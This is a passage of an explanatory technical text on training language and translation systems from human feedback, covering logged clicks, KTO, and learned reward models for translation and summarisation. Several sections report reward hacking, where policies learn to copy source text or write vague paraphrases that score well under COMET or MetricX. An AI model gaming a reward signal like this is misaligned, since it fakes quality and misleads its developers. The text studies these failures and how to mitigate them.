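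The searches were more useful than the stars for several reasons. Shoppers had a reason to word their queries carefully, because they wanted to find something. A query also identifies particular words, whereas a star rating covers the whole title. Most importantly, a developer can check any new translation against the query without asking the shopper again. The system can therefore try alternatives and receive a reward for each one, which avoids the central problem of logged ratings.

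A click suggests that the product suited the search, so the query is a plausible description of the product. The reward itself comes from the query, much as a simulated rating comes from a reference, except that the query covers only a few words of the title.

Clicks are also more common than ratings. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, a 2026 paper on a service that finds and summarises research, found thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes on less than 2% of reports. Users clicked on links in at least 15% of the reports from one of its tools, and those who clicked were more likely to come back than those who gave a thumbs-up. However, clicks evidently depend on many other things as well as quality, since links in reports that a language model judged good had an average click rate of 5.5%, against 3.8% for poor ones.

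Query recall measures success at a task, which depends only partly on translation quality. The rewards for matching words raised BLEU by only 0.13 points over training on the same text without them, although TER improved by about one point. In one title for a make-up brush set, the system learned from the rewards to use the shoppers' word for brushes, "brochas". But it translated "foundation" as "fundación", a charitable foundation, where eBay's system had correctly used "base". No query in that example mentioned foundation, so the translation of that word did not affect the reward.

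### Asking users about parts of an output

Explicit feedback can also work if users get questions they can answer. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, trained a system that turns English questions into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public map database. Users can't easily judge its answers. Few people could tell, for example, whether Paris has 951 hotels. Most can't read the queries either.

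The researchers therefore converted each query into a list of simple statements, such as that the town is Paris, and users marked each statement right or wrong. Nine recruits checked 995 queries, one person per query. Each query took 16.4 seconds on average, so the whole log took about four and a half hours of work. A program then matched each answer to the query tokens it concerned.

The starting system was trained on 2,000 questions paired with correct queries and had an F1 score of 57.45%. F1 combines how many questions the system answers with how many of its answers are right. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from the human log and from a larger log of 22,765 queries with simulated feedback.

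| Training | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on fully correct queries only | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| DPM | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| DPM with reweighting | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Feedback on individual tokens | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Feedback on individual tokens, with reweighting | +0.99 | +6.96 |

The best method beat both the starting system and supervised training on correct queries, and the differences were statistically significant. The gain was small, at one point, but the log was also small. Unlike eBay's star ratings, this feedback contained usable information about quality.

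Feedback on tokens helps because 464 of the 995 queries contained at least one error. Supervised training on only the correct queries discards those 464. With token feedback, the system can still learn from the correct parts of a query whose only mistake is, for example, a tag for retail land where the user wanted a florist. Correct tokens get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so this method amounts to ordinary supervised training that skips the wrong tokens.

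Reweighting is awkward for neural networks because its denominator is computed over the whole log and changes with every update. Lawrence and Riezler recalculated the denominator four times in each pass through the data and treated it as a constant in between. Reweighting this way loses its formal justification, but it improved both kinds of training on the larger log.

Ordinary users of a live service, unlike the recruits, might not fill in a form after every question. Still, the experiment suggests that the design of the question matters as much as the learning objective. Kreutzer and colleagues similarly call for research on the interfaces that collect feedback in their 2020 overview. They also consider it promising to train a reward model on reliable ratings first, as a study of 800 student-rated translations had done after eBay's failure. They caution that nobody had yet measured how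 much bias such a model would introduce or how much noise it would remove.

### Thumbs up and down without a reward model

Chat services now log many thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train on human judgments without a separate reward model, requires pairs of responses to the same prompt, which such logs rarely contain. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs only one response to a prompt and one vote on it. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

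KTO compares the model in training, p, with a frozen copy from before training, p_ref. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, it defines

r = log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

This is positive if training has made the response more probable. The reference point, z₀, is the average of *r* over responses that the current model would produce itself. It measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the frozen copy. Training then maximises the average of

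v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a thumbs-up

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a thumbs-down

The logistic function σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The constant β controls how quickly it rises and flattens. λ_D and λ_U are the weights of desirable and undesirable responses.

KTO makes thumbs-up responses more probable and thumbs-down responses less probable, whereas DPM would ignore a response with a reward of 0. The size of each update is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is largest when *r* equals z₀. For example, if β is 0.1, z₀ is close to 0, and training has made every token of a 300-token response 10% more probable, then *r* is about 29 and another thumbs-up for that response has only a fifth of its original effect. Unlike DPM, KTO therefore doesn't keep pushing logged responses towards a probability of 1.

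The same flattening limits the effect of suspicious votes. If a response has a thumbs-up but training on the other votes has made it much less probable, KTO largely ignores it as too hard to learn from. This helps when the user clicked the wrong button, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the model will also fail to learn from correct votes on unusual cases.

Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling many responses, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt. To handle unequal numbers of votes, KTO weights each thumbs-up by λ_D and each thumbs-down by λ_U. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the total weight of the thumbs-up between 1 and 1.5 times that of the thumbs-down. The paper-review website in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* has 1.44 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, so equal weights would do. With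 ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, each thumbs-up would need 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down.

For the comparison of KTO with DPO, each existing pair was split into one desirable and one undesirable response. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
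| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The row with one response per prompt is closest to a real log, and that setup still beats DPO with half as many responses. In the last row, a straight line replaces the flattening curve, so the updates never weaken, and performance on the reasoning tasks collapsed.

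In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable responses before training, and KTO still outperformed DPO. An even simpler method, which gave stored responses rewards of +1 and −1, matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. The method was unstable and sensitive to its settings.

None of these tests used votes from a live service. The labels in the table came from synthetic feedback, and mathematics scores don't measure whether users would be happier. KTO also can't correct for votes that contain no information. A developer could turn eBay's star ratings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes by choosing a cut-off, but if the stars are practically random, the votes will be too. KTO also can't determine which unseen responses users would have preferred. When a thumbs-down lowers the probability of a response, the freed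 probability goes to alternatives that nobody has rated, as it does with reweighted DPM.

Researchers have since adapted KTO to other kinds of labels and models. *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses it to learn from records of whether software changes succeeded, with extra weight on failures. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adds feedback on individual functions, much as Lawrence and Riezler added feedback on individual tokens. *ToolRec* (2026) uses KTO to suggest queries in on-device assistants, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to train diffusion language models. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026), on translating historical Vietnamese manuscripts,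 recommends KTO when undesirable responses are noisy, scarce or only partly paired. Labels from running code or from a failed software update record what happened, so they avoid much of the ambiguity that made eBay's star ratings useless.

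## Learning a reward model from ratings of translations

The doubly controlled objective combined logged ratings with a reward model's predictions of how people would rate other translations. A developer can also use the predictions alone, in place of human ratings, while training the policy.

### Arguments for a reward model

The simplest reason to train a reward model is that it lets a developer use each rating many times. Used as a direct reward, a rating of B ("Heavy thunderstorm over the capital") produces one update and goes out of date as the policy changes. Used to train a reward model, the same rating affects the predicted score of every later translation that resembles B. The developer can also try a new learning rate or train a larger policy without paying raters again, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

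A reward model can score every translation that the policy samples, including ones nobody has read. This makes it practical to sample several translations of each sentence and compare them, which worked best in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's simulations. The policy can also train on any source text, even if nobody has rated a translation of it.

A reward model's predictions may be less noisy than the ratings it was trained on. Suppose 100 rated translations each leave out a word, and each has one rating with a standard deviation of 0.25. No single rating reliably measures how much people mind the omission, but a network that learns one penalty for omissions in effect averages all 100, which reduces the noise to 0.25/√100, or 0.025. This works only if the network can recognise the omissions as the same kind of mistake and the raters' errors are independent.

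Finally, with a reward model, training doesn't have to wait for ratings, because people can provide them over several weeks before it starts. Learning from logged ratings has this advantage too, but it doesn't provide scores for new translations.

### How many ratings a prediction is worth

Suppose again that individual ratings of a translation have a standard deviation of 0.25 around the average that a large group would give. Suppose also that the reward model's predictions typically miss this average by 0.10. The average of *n* independent ratings has a typical error of 0.25/√n, so the two are equally accurate when

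n = (0.25 / 0.10)² = 6.25

The average of six ratings has a typical error of 0.102, slightly worse than the model's prediction, and the average of seven has a typical error of 0.094. A developer would need seven people to rate each translation to get an average more accurate than the model. That number depends heavily on how accurate the model is.

| Typical error of the reward model | Ratings per translation needed to match it |
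|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 6.25 |
| 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 1 |

An error of 0.10 would have been optimistic for early reward models. The one that Lawrence and colleagues trained for TED talks missed the simulated ratings by 15 BLEU points on average, an error of 0.15. Three human ratings would be more accurate than a model with that error.

The reward model's accuracy on single translations also overstates how much it helps training. In the three-candidate example, an update from one direct rating has a variance of 0.077 after subtracting the baseline. If the model's errors behaved like independent noise, replacing the rating with a prediction would reduce the variance due to raters from 0.039 to 0.006. Sampling translations would still contribute 0.038, for a total of 0.044. By this measure, a prediction is worth about 1.7 direct ratings rather than six. The larger advantage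 is that the model can make a million more predictions with very little compute.

### Errors that training exploits

Averaging two people's ratings of the same translation partly cancels their errors, because the errors differ. A reward model, though, makes the same error every time it scores that translation, so scoring it again neither removes nor reveals the error.

Training can also make a rare error common. Suppose the policy copies the German headline unchanged one time in 100, and otherwise produces A, B and C in the same proportions as before. The reward model scores A, B and C perfectly but gives the copy a 1, when English readers would give it a 0. Its typical error over all the policy's outputs (the root of the average squared error) is √(0.01 × 1²), or 0.10, which is the accuracy assumed in the calculation above.

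Training on these predictions works well at first. The policy samples B much more often than the copy, so the average updates mainly favour B, and the true expected reward climbs from 0.60 to nearly 0.9. By then the baseline is also about 0.9, and only the copy has a predicted reward clearly above it. The copy's probability grows, slowly at first, until the policy copies the headline every time, with a predicted reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Training on human ratings, even with far larger random errors, would have led the policy to B.

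This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, in which the predicted reward rises while real quality falls. *RIVAL* (2025) defines the related term "reward hacking" as exploiting flaws in the reward signal instead of achieving the real goal. Measuring the reward model's average error before training gives little protection, because the developer measures it on the starting policy's outputs, which training then changes.

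Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied the same trade-off between noise and bias in comparisons of finished systems. They used 1,324 pairs of translation systems from the 2016 to 2019 WMT evaluations and estimated how often each scoring method would pick the worse system.

| Scoring method | Wrong choices | Part due to bias | Part due to its own variance |
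|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 6.5% | 0 | 4.7% |
| BERTScore | 10.2% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| BLEU | 14.1% | 12.7% | 0.7% |

(The remainder comes from noise in the human ratings that defined the better system. BERTScore is an automatic metric that compares the meanings of words with those in a reference, as a language model represents them.)

These evaluations had more than 1,300 human ratings per system. BERTScore was as accurate as an average of about 600 human ratings per system, so a developer with fewer ratings would have done better to trust the metric, despite its bias. Even an annotator who always gave the correct score would have needed about 300 judgments to match BERTScore, because the translations themselves vary in quality. Such an annotator would need at least 10,000 judgments to detect a difference of one point on a 100-point scale.

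These results support using predictions when quality differences are small, but only if the bias is also small. When Wei and Jia repeated the analysis on summaries, even the best metrics ranked the worse system higher in almost 30% of pairs, nearly always because of bias. They also assumed that the crowd workers and researchers who supplied most of the ratings were unbiased, although professional linguists often rank systems differently.

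A metric's bias matters less when comparing finished systems than when training one. If BERTScore overrates two systems by the same amount, the better one still scores higher. But training a policy on the metric moves it towards translations the metric overrates, so the bias changes during training.

### A reward model from 800 translations

Kreutzer and colleagues built a reward model from the students' ratings of 800 translated TED sentences, although these ratings agreed poorly with each other even after standardising. The researchers averaged each translation's standardised ratings across the students and scaled the averages to between 0 and 1.

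The network reads the source sentence and the translation as sequences of word pieces. It looks for informative runs of two to 15 pieces and combines 700 such features into a predicted score, r̂(y). Training on ratings is ordinary regression, which minimises the average squared difference between the predictions and the *n* observed scores:

L = (1/n) Σ (r(yᵢ) − r̂(yᵢ))²

Pairwise comparisons don't provide a score to predict. For these, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which converts two predicted scores into the probability that people prefer the first translation:

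P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp r̂(y₁) / (exp r̂(y₁) + exp r̂(y₂))

If Q is the share of raters who actually preferred each translation, the loss for one pair is

L = −[Q(y₁ ≻ y₂) log P(y₁ ≻ y₂) + Q(y₂ ≻ y₁) log P(y₂ ≻ y₁)]

and training minimises its average over all the pairs. For example, predicted scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give the first translation a 57% chance of being preferred. If three out of four raters preferred it, the loss is lowest at a probability of 75%, so training pushes the scores apart until they differ by log 3, or about 1.1. Adding the same number to both scores changes nothing. Comparisons therefore teach the network how far apart two translations of a sentence are, but not whether either is any good.

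Eight hundred translations are too few to train such a network without overfitting, or memorising the examples instead of learning what makes a translation good. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore added simulated ratings from text that already had reference translations. They translated 10,000 sentences of general text, kept nine translations of each, and scored all 90,000 with BLEU. About four in five training batches came from this simulated data and the rest from the human judgments.

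The predictions were still poor. The researchers compared them with the TER of 1,314 other translations. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of −1, because a lower TER is better. The regression model reached −0.22 when trained on human ratings and −0.26 when trained on simulated ratings of the same translations. The comparison model reached only −0.13 with either. Using only the eight most consistent raters' ratings improved the regression model slightly, from −0.22 to −0.23.

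Next, the researchers used these models to adapt a German-to-English system, trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text, to TED talks. The policy sampled five translations of each source sentence, and the reward was the predicted score minus a running average. They set the temperature to 0.5, which keeps samples close to the most probable translation, to keep the policy from producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For comparison, they trained the same system directly on the 800 logged ratings with reweighted DPM. The table shows BLEU on unseen talks.

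| Training | Simulated ratings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Direct training on 800 logged ratings | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Direct rewards for every sampled translation | 32.5 | not tested |

The regression model produced a gain of 1.1 points, compared with 0.5 for direct training on the same human ratings. The comparison model's gain fell in between. By contrast, a reward model trained on shoppers' star ratings at eBay had learned almost nothing.

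The shortage of rated translations seems to have been a bigger obstacle than rater noise. Simulated and human ratings gave almost identical results with every training method that used both, and training on the more consistent raters didn't raise BLEU. But when every sampled translation received its own simulated score, BLEU rose by 5.5 points, and training on references would have raised it by up to seven. The reward model's predictions were a weak substitute for real scores, but real scores would have been expensive. One pass through the 153,000 sentences in the TED training data, with five samples each, would need 765,000 ratings, which would cost $76,500 at ten cents each.

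The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of predicting ratings, because the two approaches differed in other ways. With a reward model, the policy tried new translations, whereas direct training reinforced only the 800 in the log. That difference is arguably part of the method, since exploration is one reason to have a reward model. A more serious problem is that the reward model also learned from 90,000 auxiliary scores that direct training never used, and Kreutzer and colleagues didn't test a reward model trained on those scores alone. Some of the 1.1 points may therefore have come from BLEU scores on general text and not from the students' ratings.

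The advantage of ratings over comparisons may not hold elsewhere. *RIVAL* describes a 2025 translation metric, ReMedy, that learns from pairwise preferences to avoid the noise in absolute ratings. The students' ratings also benefited from standardising, which wasn't possible with comparisons, and another group's ratings might have needed it less.

### Asking only when a prediction is uncertain

A developer can also collect ratings while the policy is learning and use the reward model to decide when to request one. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tested this on a telephone service with information about 150 restaurants and other venues in Cambridge. Paid callers had tasks such as finding an expensive English restaurant and asking for its phone number and address. The policy chose the service's next action,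 such as confirming the area or suggesting a restaurant. It received 20 points for a successful call, minus one point for each turn.

The service could judge whether a call had succeeded by asking the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?", but the answers were unreliable. Callers often forgot part of the task, and one in the paper's example reports success without having asked for the address. Others paid too little attention to answer consistently.

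The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the outcome of a new call from similar earlier calls and measures how uncertain the prediction is. A separate network first compressed each call into 64 numbers so that the model could compare calls of different lengths. A noise term allowed two nearly identical calls to have different ratings.

At the start, the service asked every caller for a rating. Over the first 50 calls, it moved to asking only when the predicted probability of success was between 0.15 and 0.85. Otherwise, it used the prediction as the reward.

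Across three training runs, the service asked callers to rate only 454 of 2,550 calls (18%). Between the 500th and 850th calls of each run, callers reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a policy trained directly on every caller's answer. The difference was statistically significant, though the two had been about equal between the 400th and 500th calls. Su and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noise term. If they are right, this is evidence that a reward model can give better training signals than the ratings it learned from. However, the problem was much easier than translation, because the policy had only 20 actions to choose from.

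The reward model was also less accurate on failed calls than on calls overall. Among the 2,096 calls where the service didn't use the caller's rating, its predictions matched the callers' own verdicts about 95% of the time, but predicting success every time would have been right in 90%. Callers reported 204 failures among these calls, and the model correctly predicted just over half of them. It rewarded the other 98 or so as successes, each time with enough confidence that the service didn't ask the caller. Asking only about uncertain cases cannot correct these confident mistakes, which are the ones a policy can exploit.

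### Translation metrics as rewards

Reward models for translation have since become much larger, partly because researchers needed better metrics for evaluation. The COMET and MetricX families are neural networks trained to predict the score a person would give a translation. They learn from human ratings that other people have already paid for, many of them from the WMT evaluations. Some versions compare a translation with a reference. Others, known as quality estimation models, use only the source and the translation, as the 2018 reward model did, so they can score translations of text that has no reference.

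By 2025, several projects were using such metrics as rewards. *RIVAL* mentions one that used xCOMET, a version of COMET that marks errors, to reward individual words according to the severity of the mistakes instead of giving every word in a translation the same reward.

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open translation models that Google's translation researchers trained with both kinds of reward. They first trained the general-purpose Gemma 3 models on translations written by people or generated by Gemini. During the reinforcement learning that followed, MetricX scored whole translations, while a model trained on four years of WMT error marks scored individual passages. Three other rewards measured overlap with generated references, how natural the language sounded, and general ability.

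For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average MetricX error fell from 4.04 to 3.09 on a scale from 0 (best) to 25. This drop alone isn't strong evidence of better translations, because the Google team had trained the model to reduce the same error and had used MetricX to select the generated translations for the first stage. COMET, which wasn't among the rewards, also improved, from 83.1 to 84.4.

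More convincing evidence comes from professional translators, who marked errors in ten language pairs. The table shows the largest models' scores for some of these pairs. Lower scores are better.

| Language pair | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 |
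| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

TranslateGemma was better for seven of the ten pairs, level for the two into German, and worse for Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. The professionals found no improvement for English to German, even though the MetricX error for that pair had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19 on a different set of texts, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the metric. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* doesn't separate the effects of the two training stages, so the gains can't be credited to the learned rewards alone.

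Policies in other projects have also learned to exploit these metrics. When *Translation with Thought* (2026) used only COMET and CometKiwi, a quality estimation version of COMET, as rewards, the reward stayed high while BLEU dropped rapidly. The policy had learned to write vague paraphrases and copy words from the source, so the drop was not just a result of different wording, which can also lower BLEU. The project then added BLEU to the reward, which brings back the need for references.

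Most languages have few reference translations, so a quality estimation model may be the only practical reward for them. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that such models fail to penalize. In one example, the system was supposed to translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese. The paper reports MetricX scores from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). A Korean translation scored −2.36, and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. The highest score shown, −2.05, went to a Chinese version with an invented ending about athletes not having to worry about safety. Training on such scores amplified the problem, and for some languages the policy learned to repeat the source sentence, much like the copied headline in the example above.

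Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. The first matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision, P, is the share of the translation's words that have a match, and recall, R, is the share of the source's words that do. The reward increases by 20 times

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

"Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" matches the German headline word for word, so it has an F1 of 1 and earns all 20 points. If the policy adds "so residents should stay indoors", only five of the output's ten words have a match. F1 falls to 0.67 and the bonus falls to 13.3 points. This drop in the bonus is far bigger than any difference between the MetricX scores in the gymnastics example.

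A model can exploit this check by copying words from the source, because a copied word matches itself perfectly. The second check therefore identifies the language of the output and gives the lowest possible reward, −25, if the language is wrong. In preliminary tests, the language detector often missed outputs that mixed two languages, so the researchers added another program to find and mask the foreign words. Training with the full reward needed no reference translations, and the resulting model outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, across 1,414 language directions.

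A developer can exploit a metric without any training by sampling many translations and keeping the one the metric scores highest. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) measured the side effects of selecting translations this way. The table compares a system's ordinary output with the output of two selection methods, averaged over languages.

| Selection | MetricX error (without reference) | xCOMET | Character overlap with reference (chrF) | TER |
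|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 63.4 |
| By MetricX only | 0.475 | 85.6 | 50.7 | 74.9 |
| By a combination of metrics | 0.781 | 86.5 | 57.1 | 63.6 |

Selecting translations by MetricX cut the MetricX error by more than half, but the translations overlapped much less with the references. Selecting by a combination of metrics reduced the error less and left the overlap almost unchanged. Low overlap doesn't prove that a translation is bad, but xCOMET improved in both cases, so a developer relying on the two learned metrics would have missed the difference in overlap. The improvement in COMET after TranslateGemma's training deserves some caution for the same reason.

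### Keeping predictions accurate as the policy changes

Combining metrics makes a reward harder to exploit, but the reward model can still lose accuracy as the policy produces new kinds of output. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured this decline in a field where rewards cost far more than human ratings. The study trained a policy to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. The true reward for a proposal is the improvement it brings, which is known only after training a model with it. For one of the study's models, a single test took about 45 hours on a top-end processor. At that rate, testing the 25,600 proposals of a typical reinforcement learning run would cost more than $16 million.

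Predictions from an existing language model served as the rewards instead. The model's prompt contained the results of 100 real experiments, and its parameters never changed. It wasn't a reward model trained on ratings, but it had the same role and weakness as one.

To check the predictions, the researchers tested some of the policy's proposals. Sign agreement is the share of these proposals for which the prediction and the test result agree on whether the proposal is better or worse than its group's average. An update makes a proposal more probable if its reward is above that average and less probable if it is below, so with a sign agreement of 0.5, the predicted rewards change the probability in the right direction only half the time.

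| Training step | Sign agreement, same 100 experiments throughout | Sign agreement, experiments added during training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

With a fixed set of experiments, the predictions went from useful to nearly worthless between steps 16 and 64, and later became misleading. One proposal, which changed how much text a small model processed before each update, shows how this happened. Its predicted reward was between 0.7 and 1.25, but its real reward was about −1.46. By step 64, the policy was making this proposal in 79% of its attempts for that model, up from about 30%.

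In the refreshed version, Lin and colleagues paused training several times, tested about 30 to 40 of the current proposals with the highest predicted rewards, and added the results to the prompt. In the first round, they tested the harmful change seven times, and it made the model worse in five of those tests. The change's predicted reward fell to −1.66, and its share of the proposals had dropped to 8% by step 64.

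The two policies learned to make different proposals, so the researchers also scored the same proposals using both the original 100 experiments and the updated set. Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. At step 96, the predictions ranked 46% correctly with the original set and 61% with the updated set. The new results themselves had therefore improved the predictions.

After three rounds of testing the highest-rated proposals, the average real improvement was 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Testing the same number of randomly chosen proposals gave only 10.8, less than the 14.8 from starting with 200 experiments instead of 100 and never refreshing the set. Random tests found the harmful change later, and one lucky result skewed the predictions about another change.

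A developer with a translation reward model could similarly ask people to rate both the translations with the highest predicted scores and those with uncertain scores. This might catch confident mistakes like the 98 or so failed restaurant calls. But it would require more ratings throughout training, and even with refreshed predictions, about a third of the proposals that Lin and colleagues' training reinforced were worse than their group's average.

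## Learning a reward model from judgments of summaries

Rating a summary takes more reading than rating a translated sentence, because the rater has to read everything the summary is supposed to cover instead of one source sentence. In the 2004 test set of the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of evaluations of summarisation systems, each topic has ten documents, so a rater would have to read about 5,900 tokens to judge a 100-token summary.

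Good summaries also differ in more ways than good translations do, because the writer has to choose what to leave out. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the discussion site Reddit. A woman fears that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress, because her mother left when she was 14, and that her crying will offend her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary covers both problems but wrongly states that she has doubts about trying on dresses at all. Another is accurate but mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four raters preferred the first summary and three preferred the second.

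### Ten comparisons instead of a hundred

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, studied a system that summarises several documents by copying sentences from them. A user compares draft summaries of one topic, and the system uses these comparisons to produce a better summary of that topic. Sokolov and colleagues' method for pairwise comparisons was the obvious choice, but it had needed hundreds of thousands of judgments on tasks such as translation.

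Gao and colleagues blame two features of the method. It uses each comparison for only one update, and it tends to show users pairs of summaries with a large predicted difference in quality. Comparing such pairs quickly separates good summaries from bad ones but does little to identify the best.

APRIL works in two stages. In the first, the user compares 10 or 100 pairs of draft summaries, and the system fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons so that it can rank any possible summary of the topic. To choose drafts for the next comparison, it estimates each draft's probability of being the best summary and picks those closest to 50%. In the second stage, reinforcement learning builds summaries sentence by sentence for 5,000 episodes, without further input from the user. The reward for a finished summary is its position in the learned ranking, so a summary that ranks above 90% of the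 alternatives earns 0.9.

Ten comparisons alone are too few to rank thousands of summaries, so the ranking also uses a ready-made formula that favours broad coverage and little repetition. The formula has a weight of 70% after 10 comparisons and 30% after 100. With 10 comparisons and no formula, none of the methods for choosing comparisons produced a better ranking than the formula alone.

The table shows results on the 2004 topics. ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, measures overlap with a reference, as BLEU does. ROUGE-1 counts single words. Without any comparisons, both methods scored 37.2.

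| Simulated user | Direct updates, 10 comparisons | Direct updates, 100 comparisons | APRIL, 10 comparisons | APRIL, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 37.8 | 39.2 | 41.0 | 41.5 |
| Answers at random 30% of the time | 37.0 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Often wrong about summaries of similar quality | 37.3 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 39.1 |

For all three simulated users, APRIL did better with 10 comparisons than direct updates did with 100. But these users chose between summaries by their ROUGE scores, so the test again used the same measure as the training. Seven people also compared the two methods' summaries of three topics, and all preferred APRIL's every time. They judged only the finished summaries, since an error-free simulated user had made the comparisons used to produce them. A follow-up, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych,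 2019), added a neural network to the second stage and reports that the method also beat the earlier one with real users.

Even so, the user has to read 20 drafts of 100 words each to get one summary, and start again for the next topic. A general summariser needs a reward model that also works on documents no rater has seen.

### A reward learned from 2,500 summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, trained a reward model on ratings of 2,500 summaries. The summaries covered 500 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with four machine summaries and one reference summary per article. Several crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary on a three-point scale, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

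At the time, most summarisers trained by reinforcement learning used ROUGE as the reward. The table shows how well different scores matched human ratings of individual summaries. A summary counts as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was one of the two best for its article.

| Score | Needs a reference | Correlation with human ratings | Share of its top choices that were good |
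|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.290 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.259 | 41% |
| Best similarity measure (InferSent) | Yes | 0.329 | 42% |
| Best learned reward without BERT | No | 0.396 | 50% |
| Learned reward with BERT | No | 0.505 | 56% |

BERT is a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Böhm and colleagues left it unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it, which helps explain why 2,500 summaries could be enough. They also turned the ratings into comparisons between summaries of the same article. Training on these comparisons worked slightly better than predicting the ratings themselves, which gave a correlation of 0.487. With the students' translation ratings, predicting the ratings had worked better.

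To test the learned reward, the researchers trained the same summariser twice, once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned reward. The summariser selects sentences from an article, and a separate network rephrases them. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE. The learned reward produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles, and ROUGE did so for 15%. However, the learned reward lowered the ROUGE-1 score from 40.9 to 39.2, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have chosen the system that people rated lower.

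This is a small test, and the crowd workers whose ratings were used to learn the reward judged only the language of each summary, such as its fluency and repetition, and not whether it covered the right content. One generated summary said that the boxer Mayweather had promised to be on time, when the article attributed the promise to his opponent, Pacquiao. Someone rating only the language has no reason to mark this down, so a reward model can't learn to penalise it from such ratings.

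### Correcting an automatic score with human ratings

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had collected those ratings, at about 15 cents per summary, to find a cheaper way of measuring a finished system's average quality. The usual method is to average human ratings of a random sample of its summaries. They averaged the following quantity instead:

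y − αg

Here *y* is the human rating of a summary, and *g* is its automatic score, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all the system's summaries. The coefficient α is the covariance between the human and automatic scores. Because *g* averages zero, subtracting it can reduce variance without introducing bias, however poor the automatic score is, just as the reward baseline does in the policy gradient.

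The saving depends on two quantities. One is ρ, the correlation between the automatic score and the average rating that a large group would give. The other is γ, the variance caused by rater disagreement divided by the variance in the summaries' real quality. The number of ratings needed falls by a factor of

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

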